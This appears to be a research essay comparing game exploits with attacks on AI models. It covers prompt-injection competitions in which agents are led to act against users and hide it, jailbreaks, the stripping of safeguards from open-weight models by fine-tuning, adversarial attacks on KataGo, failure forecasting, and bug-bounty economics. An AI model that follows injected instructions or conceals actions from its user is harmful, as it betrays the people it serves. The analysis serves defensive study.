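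A company that wants to stop a jailbreak usually has no such line to correct. Instead, it trains the model further on examples of bad requests and the refusals the model should have given. This changes the probabilities of many answers at once, and nobody can list the inputs for which a refusal is now certain. Williams-King and colleagues argue that such training tends to stop a particular attack while leaving similar ones open, because a model can receive far more inputs than any set of examples can cover.

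Prompt injection may be even harder to remove. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares it with SQL injection, a well-known weakness in websites. If a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, the visitor can slip in a command of their own. Programmers can stop this completely by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from everything before it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and recommends limits outside the model. One such limit is that a model reading a stranger's email should have no more access than the stranger would.

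This objection to the comparison with games is weaker than it looks. The *Super Mario World* credits exploit relied on the same confusion of data with instructions. Engineers have since developed ways to keep the two apart in ordinary programs, but old games never got them. Even a complete fix can take a long time to spread. Attacks on website databases were first described in the 1990s and did not peak until around 2010.

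Carlini gives a more discouraging precedent from AI itself. Image-recognition systems can mistake a cat for guacamole after barely visible changes to the picture. Researchers wrote over 9,000 papers on this problem in ten years and made little progress. Carlini cut one published defence's accuracy under attack to 5% by changing a single character in the code that tested it. Carlini could check such a defence within two days, but in 2024 thought nobody knew how to do the same for a language model.

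Rando and colleagues concede that newer models may be harder than older ones to break with typical attacks, but they see hardly any improvement against the best attacks. If they are right, an AI company should expect a fix to make an attack rarer, whereas a game company can expect a fix to remove one fault entirely.

### Undefended games and tolerant studios

None of the 237 Mario glitches that Forward and colleagues studied was a fault in a security feature, because the games had no security features. Nintendo relied on cartridges being hard to copy. But *EarthBound*, a game for the same console as *Super Mario World*, did have a security feature, which made enemies extremely strong if it detected that the game was a copy.

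Developers also design games to keep running when something odd happens, since a crash would destroy the player's progress. Other software might refuse the action or stop. Forward and colleagues suggest that this design makes games more prone to strange behaviour, and that developers may not want to remove all of it because it is part of the fun. Scully-Blaker, in *The Speedrunning museum of accidents*, describes speedrunning as a way of curating glitches for an audience.

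The record of old console games shows what a crowd can do when nobody is trying to stop it, so it probably exaggerates what the same crowd could do to a hosted model. It is a better guide to open-weight models, whose makers can't intervene after release. The record of MMOs and competitive shooters doesn't have this limitation, because their operators try to stop exploits.

AI companies do not always try hard to defend their models either. In *Jailbreaking*, Van hamme claims that they do not care about jailbreaks and says it is hard to disagree with them entirely, because a successful jailbreak mostly reveals what people could find in a textbook or with a search engine. The article cites nothing later than 2024, though, and models have become far more capable since. Van hamme expected the harm to grow as models took on tasks such as making payments.

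### Changing the model instead

A speedrunner who edits the game can't claim a record, so runners have to find faults in the original. Someone who wants a forbidden answer has no reason to follow such a rule. Van hamme expects serious attackers to alter a model they run themselves, because they only have to do that once and the change lasts, while they would have to keep revising a jailbreak for a hosted model.

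Many attackers can skip even that job. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have already made thousands of open-weight models with their safeguards deliberately disabled. They do this by fine-tuning, or further training a finished model on a small set of examples. Developers have tried to make models that resist fine-tuning, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* says that fewer than 100 examples can undo these protections. Others have tried to make models forget dangerous knowledge. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that such methods have hidden the knowledge without removing it, and that training on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken some of the best methods. Leaving harmful topics out of the original training data seems to work better.

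*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make removing safeguards burdensome. Anti-cheat engineers say something similar about cheating, but they can respond to a new cheat a week later, while a developer can't change a model that people have already downloaded.

Hosting a model does not always prevent this, because some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than $0.20, was enough to undermine the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. A provider can still inspect the examples, filter the answers or withdraw the service.

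The argument also applies only to attackers who want a model's help. Someone who plants a prompt injection in an email has to trick the model that reads the victim's inbox, because a model altered on the attacker's own computer has no access to the victim's files. Similarly, someone who wants a discount from an AI shopkeeper has to persuade that particular model. Experience with MMOs and anti-cheat remains relevant to these attackers, however many open-weight models people can download.

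The table sets out the differences and how each one affects the lesson from games.

| Feature | Old console games | MMOs and online shooters | Hosted models | Open-weight models | Effect on the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes after release | None to copies already sold | Frequent | Frequent, often unannounced | None to downloaded copies | Hosted models are easier to defend than console games |
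| Same input, same result | Yes | Seldom, because other players act too | No | Nearly, with fixed settings | Attacks are less reliable, but so are refusals |
| Private search | Yes | Client only | No | Yes | Easier to defend if hosted |
| Judging success | Clock, plus voted rules | Operator's rules | Disputed for text, clearer for actions | Disputed for text, clearer for actions | Harder to tell whether a defence works |
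| Effect of a fix | Removes one fault, in new copies only | Removes one fault for everyone | Makes failures rarer, without a guarantee | Users can undo it | Models are harder to defend |
| Defences | Almost none | Server checks, anti-cheat, bans | Training, filters, monitoring, bans | Mainly training, which users can remove | Console games exaggerate the danger to hosted models |
| Altering the system | Possible, but not for records | Client only | Only where the provider offers fine-tuning | Unrestricted | Harder to defend if downloadable |

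## Does the supply of exploits run out?

Most of the evidence suggests that new exploits become harder to find while a system stays the same, but that attackers keep finding them. A company that fixes every exploit it learns of can therefore expect attackers to find new ones less often, but is unlikely to leave them with nothing to find.

### A 0.5% success rate over 12,000 attempts

If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is the success rate per attempt. With a success rate of 0.5%, that chance is 39% for 100 attempts and 99% for 1,000. By this calculation, no task given to an AI agent would stay safe for long.

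Real attackers do not behave like this. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides data for checking this. It describes a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes, run by Gray Swan AI, which had also organised the 2025 agent competition. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded, or about one in 31. The tasks, models and definition of success had all changed since 2025, so comparing the two competitions' overall success rates would show little about progress.

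Every attack was a prompt injection. In each of 41 scenarios, the participant could write text in one place that the agent would read, such as an email, a code comment or a web advertisement. The aim was usually to make the agent do something its user would not want and then conceal it. In one scenario, the user asked whether there were any urgent emails, and the participant had to get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, a program checked what the agent had done, and an AI judge checked whether the agent's answer showed any sign of the attack.

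The conditions favoured the attackers. They saw the whole conversation in advance and knew which action to trigger, and the organisers asked AI companies to switch off their extra filters. But the agent took only one turn, so attackers could not build up pressure over a long conversation.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, though newer models have since overtaken both. Participants made 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 across the 37 scored scenarios. If those attempts were spread evenly, at about 324 per scenario, and each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, participants would have broken about 30 scenarios (80%). They actually broke 13 (35%).

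Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded about 60 times but broke only 13 scenarios. If the successes had been spread across scenarios at random, 16 would have been enough to break that many. Some scenarios were probably much harder than others, and participants could choose where to attack and repeat whatever had worked.

Differences in difficulty alone can explain most of the gap. Suppose that attacks succeed 1.4% of the time on a third of the scenarios and 0.05% of the time on the rest. The average is still 0.5%, but 324 attempts on each scenario would break only 43% of them. Ten times as many attempts would break 87%, and the remainder would take far longer. The average success rate is therefore a poor guide to how long it will take to break the hardest scenarios.

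Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same pattern in jailbreaks. They analysed an earlier experiment in which researchers attacked several models with many variations of 159 harmful requests. For any single request, the chance that every attempt would fail shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all the requests, that chance usually shrank much more slowly, roughly as a power law, because a few requests were very resistant. With an exponent of 0.3, attackers would need ten times as many attempts to halve it. No request was that resistant on Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. Every one eventually succeeded, and the average chance of failure fell faster than a power law.

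Power laws may overstate how many attempts the most resistant requests need before a model complies. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the exponent drifts as the number of attempts grows, because extremely resistant requests are rarer than a true power law implies. Its five-parameter model, fitted to at most 100 variations of each request, predicted the results for 10,000. The experiments tested only random variations, on five open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters. Neither study's mathematics covers a person who learns from each failure.

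### Why successes are not the same as exploits

For every model in the 2026 competition, the running total of successes rose almost in a straight line with the number of attempts. This doesn't prove that the supply of exploits is constant, because nobody fixed anything while the competition was running. An attack that worked on the first day would probably still work on the last, and participants could use it again, so the line would have been just as straight if each model had only a handful of weaknesses.

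The organisers removed exact duplicates of an attack on the same model and scenario, but an attack counted as new if a single word changed. One participant used a template to tell the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. The 63 nearly identical attacks made from this template succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Several models' totals rose more steeply for a while, perhaps because participants had found a good method and were reusing it.

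The 50 most active participants made about 88% of the 272,000 attempts and a similar share of the successful ones. The attempts are therefore closer to a few dozen people's ideas, each tried thousands of times, than to separate ideas. A different 50 people might have found different weaknesses.

The organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others to see how well they transferred. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks on resistant models exploit something more basic in how models follow instructions. A possible simpler explanation for the asymmetry is that attacks differ mainly in strength, and models in how much they can withstand, so an attack strong enough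 for the most resistant model will usually beat the others too.

On either explanation, better training seems to remove many exploits at once. Of the rerun attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not taken part in the competition, compared with 45% on its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older model, since the organisers had included 344 of the attacks because they had worked on it. But even if all 344 had worked again, the others would have succeeded against it about 37% of the time. The rerun can't show how many new attacks would work on Gemini 3 Pro, because nobody had yet designed any for it.

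Many successful attacks also failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Whether an attack works on a given try is therefore partly luck. An attacker who tries each method only once will miss about half of the exploits that work half the time, so the competition may have missed some real weaknesses as well as counting others many times.

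### Many faults of different sizes

Long before chatbots existed, software engineers faced the question of whether bugs run out. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, tried to explain why large programs become reliable so slowly. If a random test triggers a certain bug with probability *E*, and programmers fix the bug as soon as it appears, its chance of surviving *t* tests is about *e*^(−*Et*). This chance falls exponentially, but a study of IBM's mainframe operating systems had found that the failure rate of the whole system fell only as *k*/*t*, where *k* is a constant.

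The difference comes from adding up bugs that appear at very different rates. Suppose a program has one bug that shows up in one test in 10, one in 100, one in 1,000, and so on, with a separate bug for each rate. After 1,000 tests, programmers have almost certainly fixed the two most common bugs. The one-in-1,000 bug has a 37% chance of surviving, and most of the rarer ones are still there. Together, the surviving bugs give the next test a 0.047% chance of failing. After 10,000 tests, that chance is 0.0047%, so ten times as much testing has made the program only ten times as reliable. If the one-in-1,000 bug had been the only one, the extra testing would have cut the failure rate by a factor of about 8,000.

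A failure rate of *k*/*t* means that the number of bugs found grows with the logarithm of the number of tests. If testers find 20 bugs between their 1,000th test and their 10,000th, they should find another 20 by their 100,000th. The supply doesn't run out, but each new batch of 20 takes ten times as many tests as the last.

This applies only to the kind of testing that people have done. Brady and colleagues say that a debugging team usually makes rapid progress at first but soon reaches diminishing returns. When somebody else then tests the program, they often find important bugs quickly because they try different things. Testing removes only the bugs that the tests reach, which is the "Murphy's law" of the title. By the same reasoning, when an AI company's own red team stops finding exploits, the company has learned mostly that this team's methods no longer find them.

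Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* applies the theory to security. Suppose a company hides its source code, which makes every security hole five times harder to find. Attackers need five times as long to find any particular hole, but so do the testers who would have reported it. More holes therefore remain, which offsets the added difficulty of finding each one. The system fails as often as it would with open code and the same amount of testing.

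The theory assumes that there are many independent holes, that people find them at random and that programmers fix them immediately. Anderson gives examples in which these assumptions fail. On average, IBM fixed a mainframe bug the eighth time customers reported it. Companies also add new code, and if they add it fast enough, the new bugs offset the fixes. Bugs can also be related, so finding one can speed up the search for others. For many years, banks had protected cash-machine PINs with special processors that few outsiders had studied. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, people soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

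All of these problems affect AI models. In the theory's terms, retraining usually makes a common fault rare, so attackers will still find it if they make enough attempts. Companies also replace their models often, and the simulation template shows how one idea can produce dozens of attacks. The *k*/*t* rule is therefore more useful as a baseline than as a forecast, because it describes what repeated attack and repair would achieve if companies fixed every fault promptly and changed nothing else.

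### What speedrun records measure

Speedrunning has a much longer public record than AI red teaming. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) studied 1,731 world records in 25 categories and found that improvements shrink according to a power law. In their model, the typical improvement after *t* records lowers the logarithm of the record time by *e*^(−2.484) × *t*^(−0.934).

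| Improvement | Typical size | Time saved on a one-hour run |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8% | 4 minutes 48 seconds |
| 10th | 1% | 35 seconds |
| 100th | 0.1% | 4 seconds |

They fitted these numbers to the first 50 records in each category, so the last row is an extrapolation. Individual improvements also vary widely. In a typical category, the tenth could easily be anything from 0.1% to nearly 8%. A few of the 25 histories also contain a sudden break from slow to fast progress, which the model isn't designed to predict. The fall in the *Ocarina of Time* record that began in January 2020 was one of these breaks.

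The table measures time saved, so it doesn't show how many exploits are left in a game. A record can fall because somebody played the known route better, and a new glitch in a level that runners already skip saves no time, however serious the fault. Improvements also have to shrink as a run approaches the shortest possible time, even if the game is still full of glitches. Attacks on AI models have no such limit, because a second way of extracting patients' records from a medical agent can do as much harm as the first.

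The waits between records are better evidence about supply. If runners made attempts at a steady rate and each attempt were a random draw from the same set of possible times, a record in the best 10% would take about ten attempts to beat. The new record would, on average, be in the best 5%, and beating it would take about 20. Erdil and Sevilla prove that the total number of attempts would grow by a factor of about 2.7 with each record. Every category in their study has at least 50 records, which would take more than 10^21 attempts at that rate.

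In practice, the waits between records hardly grow. This may be partly because more people take up a game and runners improve with practice. But runners also combine new tricks with old ones, as they did in the 2024 route through *Ocarina of Time*. If exploits can be combined, each discovery can add to the supply as well as reduce it. Charles Jones has used a similar idea to explain economic growth, with new recipes made from old ones. Erdil and Sevilla are not convinced that this idea explains records, because a model can fit almost any history if the number of attempts can be adjusted freely.

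### Nine rounds of retraining

Go provides a cleaner test than speedrunning because researchers could fix a program, attack it again and measure how much effort each step took. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2025) studies KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human. Earlier researchers had trained an attacking program that beat KataGo in 97% of games, even though human amateurs can beat the attacker. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, and KataGo does not detect that the ring is about to be captured. Human novices can easily learn to avoid this trap.

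KataGo's developer added positions of this kind to its training, and the program learned to defend well against the original attacker. The researchers then trained the attacker further, and it won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 version. They also found an unrelated attack that makes KataGo needlessly give away two stones, which won 91% of games when KataGo spent less time searching through possible moves. After the developer added examples of both attacks to the training, another version of the ring attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 program, even though KataGo was searching about 1,000 times as much as it needs to play at a superhuman level.

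The researchers next trained their own version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. The final version won nearly all its games against the attackers from earlier rounds, but a newly trained attacker still beat it 42% of the time at the highest level of search. A new program that used a different type of neural network from KataGo's lost 78% of its games to an adapted attacker. In 2024, another team built a hybrid of the two types, which was more resistant but still vulnerable.

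Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. A human Go player would say they all exploit one weakness, which years of retraining have failed to remove, but each variation was new enough to work against KataGo again. Counting exploits in a language model is difficult for the same reason, since the 63 attacks that used the simulation template could count as 63 exploits or as one.

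The defences did make attacks harder. The researchers separately trained another attacker, using less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defence. It won 81% of its games against the final version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096. At that higher level, the original attacker had won 97% of games against the unprotected program. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, also notes that new attacks took more computing power to find than attacks on an undefended KataGo.

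During the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, but nobody has assembled one yet. Go should be an easy case, because an attacker can only make legal moves and nobody disputes who won. Since nine rounds did not exhaust the exploits even in Go, a few rounds are unlikely to exhaust them in a language model, which accepts any text.

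### Forecasting failures before they happen

A company would like to know how many failures are left before attackers find them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this from requests that came close to causing a failure. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. Collect a sample of, say, 1,000 requests. For each one, measure the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, even if it almost always refuses.
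2. Take the ten requests with the highest probabilities.
3. Plot how rare each of these requests is against its probability, using a scale on which the points should lie close to a straight line. The choice of scale comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that also deals with floods and other rare extremes.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests that the model will receive after release, and read off how dangerous the worst of them is likely to be.

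In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the researchers used samples of 900 requests to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer to any request in a set of 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. That margin is wide, but a company that only counted harmful answers in a small sample might see none and learn almost nothing.

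Other researchers have found a way to measure the probability that a single request produces a harmful answer with fewer samples. If a request produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, 500 ordinary samples will contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method in which researchers make an unsafe copy of the model that misbehaves often, sample from the copy, and weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. The method can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and it needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

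All such estimates depend on which requests the model is expected to receive. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists nine recent papers on rare failures and names predicting these requests as one of the two main difficulties, along with the rarity of the failures. Jones and colleagues assumed that requests after release would resemble those in their sample and did not test attackers who adapt.

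Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain what happens when that assumption fails. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model break its rules. A test with a million prompts will probably include none of these, but ten billion prompts after release will include about 100. If the dangerous prompts differ in kind from the rest, the worst prompts in the test are a poor guide to them, and the forecast line is too low. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tried. They were forecasting a mild failure, an answer that begins with an offensive word.

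The proposed remedy is to train the model itself until forecasts about it become accurate. In two artificial tests, this cut the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60. The improvement on the toxic prompts was smaller, typically a factor of about three.

An attacker with a new idea will write the kind of prompt that the test didn't include. These methods are therefore better at predicting how often known kinds of attack will work at a larger scale than whether someone will invent a new kind. A December 2019 forecast of the *Ocarina of Time* record would have had the same weakness.

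### How to tell a shrinking supply from a constant one

To test whether the supply runs out, we can count the distinct exploits that attackers have found after a given number of attempts. Success rates can't show this, because they count every repeat of an old exploit. Suppose attackers find 20 new exploits between their 1,000th attempt and their 10,000th. If they keep finding new ones at a constant rate, they should find 200 more by their 100,000th attempt. If the rate follows the *k*/*t* rule, they should find another 20. If the system has a small pool of exploits that are all about equally hard to find, they should find almost none. These predictions differ enough that even rough data could distinguish them, provided the record covers enough attempts.

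A record that could show whether exploits run out would have to include failed attempts to find them. Speedrun leaderboards leave out almost all failures, and public lists of security holes don't show how much work went into finding each one. Anderson cites a study of such lists by Eric Rescorla, who found that the supply of holes was shrinking very slowly at most. After allowing for possible bias in the data, Rescorla could not rule out that the supply was constant.

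Researchers would also have to agree in advance on what counts as one exploit. Dziemian and colleagues have grouped some of their attacks by similarity of wording. Dating the first attack in each group would show whether participants were still finding new methods at the end or only reusing old ones. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart both have the full data and could do this now. A lack of new methods late on would be hard to interpret, though, because participants who already had a working method had little reason to look for another. Blocking each method as soon as someone found it would force them to keep searching.

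Ecologists can estimate how many animals live in a lake without catching them all, and the same method could estimate how many exploits a model has. Suppose two teams attack the same model without communicating. One finds 40 exploits, the other finds 30, and 12 of these are found by both. The second team has therefore found 30% of the first team's exploits. If it has also found 30% of all the exploits, the total is 100. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones. A company could repeat the exercise after a round of fixes to see whether the estimate falls.

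Comparisons over time need something that stays the same. Gray Swan plans to hold its competition regularly, with new scenarios and the latest models each time. That will keep the test relevant, but if success rates fall, nobody will know whether the models improved or the scenarios got harder. Reusing a few secret scenarios in each competition would help, as would timing the same experts on each new safeguard. Each competition could also include the same old model. If participants broke it more often every year, attackers would be getting better, and a steady success rate against the newest models would then mean defenders were keeping pace.

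## Who finds exploits, and whom do they tell?

A company can fix only the exploits it finds or hears about. Which ones it can fix therefore depends partly on who else is searching, and on whether they publish what they find, sell it, report it or keep it to themselves.

### A large crowd or a few experts

In September 2025, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, and Hack The Box, a security-training site, held a ten-day contest with 11 tasks. In most of them, players had to get a chatbot to reveal information it was meant to protect. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) report in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* that 213 of the 217 active players (98%) solved the first task, but only 74 (34%) solved the last, which was to obtain private performance reviews.

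The 98% is less impressive than it sounds, because players counted as active only if they solved at least one task. Another 287 people registered but solved none, and some of them may have tried. The last task is more informative. Of the 93 active players who solved fewer than ten tasks, 46 attempted the last one and only one succeeded.

A larger crowd helps mainly because it is more likely to include somebody with a rare skill. If a third of players can solve a task, a random group of ten will almost certainly include one who can. If only one in 1,000 can solve it, the group must have about 3,000 players for a 95% chance of including one who can.

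Anthropic's February 2025 jailbreak challenge was closer to the second case. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with the model. Four teams passed all eight levels, but only one used a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on a whole range of forbidden questions. If that team was one person, and Anthropic had admitted only 100 of the 339 participants at random, it would have had a 30% chance of including that person.

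Companies can't always identify the experts in advance. Joey Melo was testing the security of ordinary software when the security company Pangea opened an AI hacking contest in March 2025. Melo spent a month on it, beat every level and was working for Pangea by June. Melo later solved all 39 challenges in another contest, HackAPrompt 2.0. In SecurityWeek's *Hacker Conversations*, Melo traces an interest in hacking to altering the files of the shooting game *Counter-Strike* as a child.

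Finding a serious flaw sometimes depends more on understanding how a model could harm people than on skill at jailbreaking. At the hacking convention DEF CON in 2024, organisers asked participants to find flaws that a language model's documentation did not mention. The winner of the prize for best single submission, writing for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes first earning a smaller bounty with a jailbreak. The winning entry showed that the model would readily summarise laws that don't exist. This took little trickery, but it required an understanding of how bad legal advice could hurt someone. The judges also influenced the search by creating a higher tier for substantial flaws and asking the winner for 20 different examples.

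Outside contests, many people share jailbreaks but few do so regularly. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreaks posted online between December 2022 and December 2023. Of the 803 accounts they identified, 79% shared a jailbreak only once. Another 28 accounts shared jailbreaks over more than 100 days, averaging nine each, or at most 18% of the collection. Sharing was much less concentrated than attacking was in the 2026 prompt-injection competition, where 50 people made 88% of the attempts.

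However, people who share a jailbreak did not necessarily invent it. Many of the 1,405 jailbreaks were rewordings of one another, including a large family that told ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, which could "do anything now". One person who took part in the scene in its first weeks thought it consisted of "at most like a dozen people" on Twitter. That guess is consistent with the 803 accounts if a few people had most of the ideas and hundreds passed them on.

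### Why speedrunners publish and others don't

Speedrunners can't set a leaderboard record with a glitch and keep it secret for long, because leaderboards require video that rivals can study frame by frame. They can still practise a new glitch privately before submitting a run.

People who exploit a game's economy have the opposite incentive, which is to keep their methods secret. Suppose a player duplicates 100 items a week and sells them for $10 each. If nine other players learn the method and the price drops to $2, the first player's weekly income falls from $1,000 to $200. The operator is also more likely to notice ten players duplicating items than one. The three corporations that took most of the profit from *EVE Online*'s starbase exploit therefore had good reason to keep it secret.

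Cheat makers have to advertise, but they sell the use of an exploit without explaining it. A subscriber downloads a program and doesn't need to know how it reads the game's memory. Collins and colleagues' estimates imply that the average site has roughly 400 to 2,200 customers a month, so one skilled maker can equip a thousand people who couldn't have found the exploit themselves. Subscriptions also pay the maker to repair the cheat whenever the game company breaks it.

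Some cheat makers share their methods. The forums MPGH and UnknownCheats, where people exchange cheats and advice on making them, contain over seven million posts. This number reflects interest more than discovery, since one exploit can generate thousands of questions and complaints. Members also share injectors, which insert a cheat's code into a running game, so newcomers can skip one of the harder parts of making a cheat. The forums also help defenders, because data from them was enough to train a program that recognises injectors by their behaviour.

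### What people who attack models want

*Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews with 28 early jailbreakers, most of whom worked on their attacks in their own time. Apart from the professionals, most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. Many did it for fun and out of curiosity, but also because they worried about what would happen if nobody tested the models openly. One wanted people to see that OpenAI did not have its technology under control.

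Many participants also mentioned recognition. One had written a post about ChatGPT that roughly 100,000 people saw, and another hoped for a job offer. None said they wanted to do harm. But Inie and colleagues looked for people who published their attacks, so anyone who sold or hid them was unlikely to be in the sample.

Jailbreakers had a kind of leaderboard. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes how JailbreakChat, the website run by Alex Albert, listed jailbreaks in order of users' votes. But unlike speedrunners, jailbreakers can get recognition without publishing their methods, by posting a screenshot of the forbidden answer and leaving out the prompt that produced it.

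Some people keep their prompts from spreading. Shen and colleagues found that jailbreaks usually appeared first on the forum Reddit or the chat service Discord, and reached prompt-collecting websites an average of 23 days later. One family of jailbreaks took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. Its users had asked each other not to post it publicly, so that AI companies wouldn't find it.

*PrompTrend* (2025), a more recent study of these communities, found that 42.9% of jailbreaks appeared first on Discord. Attacks from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time, compared with 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone who monitors only public collections will therefore tend to see jailbreaks late. Most of the attacks failed, so the number of jailbreaks in circulation is a poor measure of how many work. Researchers can't count attacks shared in channels they haven't joined,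 and the best ones may be there.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that people's jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversations, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking. It concludes that users are stuck at a certain level of complexity and that new, complex attacks may come only from academic research. This doesn't quite follow, because a simple attack can be new and effective, as the DAN prompt was. The study also can't show what attackers do with open-weight models they run privately.

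### What companies pay for

Companies that sell ordinary software have long paid outsiders to report security holes. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which examines how people report flaws in AI, puts the total at millions of dollars a year. AI companies have been slower to do this for flaws in their models. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that make AI products and found that 40% paid bounties of some kind and 36% had no public way to report a flaw. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws specifically.

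Only three of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them, while ten of 14 accepted reports of prompt injection. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. The first reason makes sense for a rude joke, but not for instructions that could help the user hurt someone else.

Of the 33 bounty programmes that published what they paid for AI flaws, 20 used the same pay scale for them as for ordinary flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the worst ordinary flaws.

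Game companies have also had to decide which exploits to pay for. In 2016 Nintendo began offering $100 to $20,000 for flaws in its 3DS handheld console, including those that made piracy or cheating possible. In 2020 Riot Games offered up to $100,000 for flaws in its anti-cheat system Vanguard that could endanger players' computers.

The leading AI companies' largest bounties for jailbreaks are more recent. In Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), an Anthropic executive said that many earlier programmes had excluded jailbreaks. Anthropic was then offering up to $15,000. By July 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak in a high-risk area, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), which compared seven companies and found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had no bounty for flaws in its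 models.

In August 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered the same amount in April 2026 for only five questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent. The increase may mean that universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, that the company thinks they would do more damage, or both.

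OpenAI chooses who takes part in these programmes, and participants must agree not to reveal their prompts, the model's answers or anything else they find. Someone who attacks models for recognition gives up most of that recognition by joining. The agreement also appears to stop participants from warning other companies whose models might have the same weakness.

Anthropic's public bounty for ordinary security flaws has looser terms. Researchers may report similar flaws to other companies, and may publish once Anthropic gives written permission. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three working days but sets no deadline for fixing the flaw. In May 2026 the programme still excluded jailbreaks, which researchers could report by email.

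The available results suggest that most participants earn little. Four teams shared $55,000 in Anthropic's February 2025 challenge, an average of about $162 for each of the 339 participants. In Anthropic's earlier test of the same kind of defence, 183 active participants spent over 3,000 hours, or about 16 hours each. If the later participants worked as long, they earned about $10 an hour on average. Many of them presumably wanted something besides money.

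### Report it or sell it

Suppose someone finds a jailbreak and has to choose between reporting it and selling it until the company fixes it. Let *F* be the bounty and *a* the chance that the company pays it, which is below 100% because the company may reject the report or have already received the same one. Let *m* be the monthly profit from selling, *T* the number of months until the fix, and *C* the expected cost of selling, such as from a lawsuit or a lost job. A finder who cares only about money should report the jailbreak if *aF* is greater than *mT* − *C*.

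Suppose a jailbreak qualifies for a $25,000 bounty with a 50% chance of payment, so reporting it is worth $12,500 on average. Selling it earns $4,000 a month until the company fixes it, minus an expected cost of $5,000. Selling is therefore worth $7,000 if the fix takes three months, which is less than reporting, and $19,000 if it takes six, which is more. The table shows how changing one number at a time moves the point at which selling becomes worth more than reporting.

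| Case | Value of reporting | Selling pays more if the fix takes longer than |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $12,500 | 4.4 months |
| Bounty doubled to $50,000 | $25,000 | 7.5 months |
| Company doesn't pay for jailbreaks | $0 | 1.3 months |
| Seller risks losing $50,000 | $12,500 | 15.6 months |

If a fix usually takes six months, the company can change the finder's decision by doubling the bounty or by halving the repair time. Faster repair is the better option because it also limits the damage from jailbreaks that nobody reports. The company could also double the value of reporting by making payment certain.

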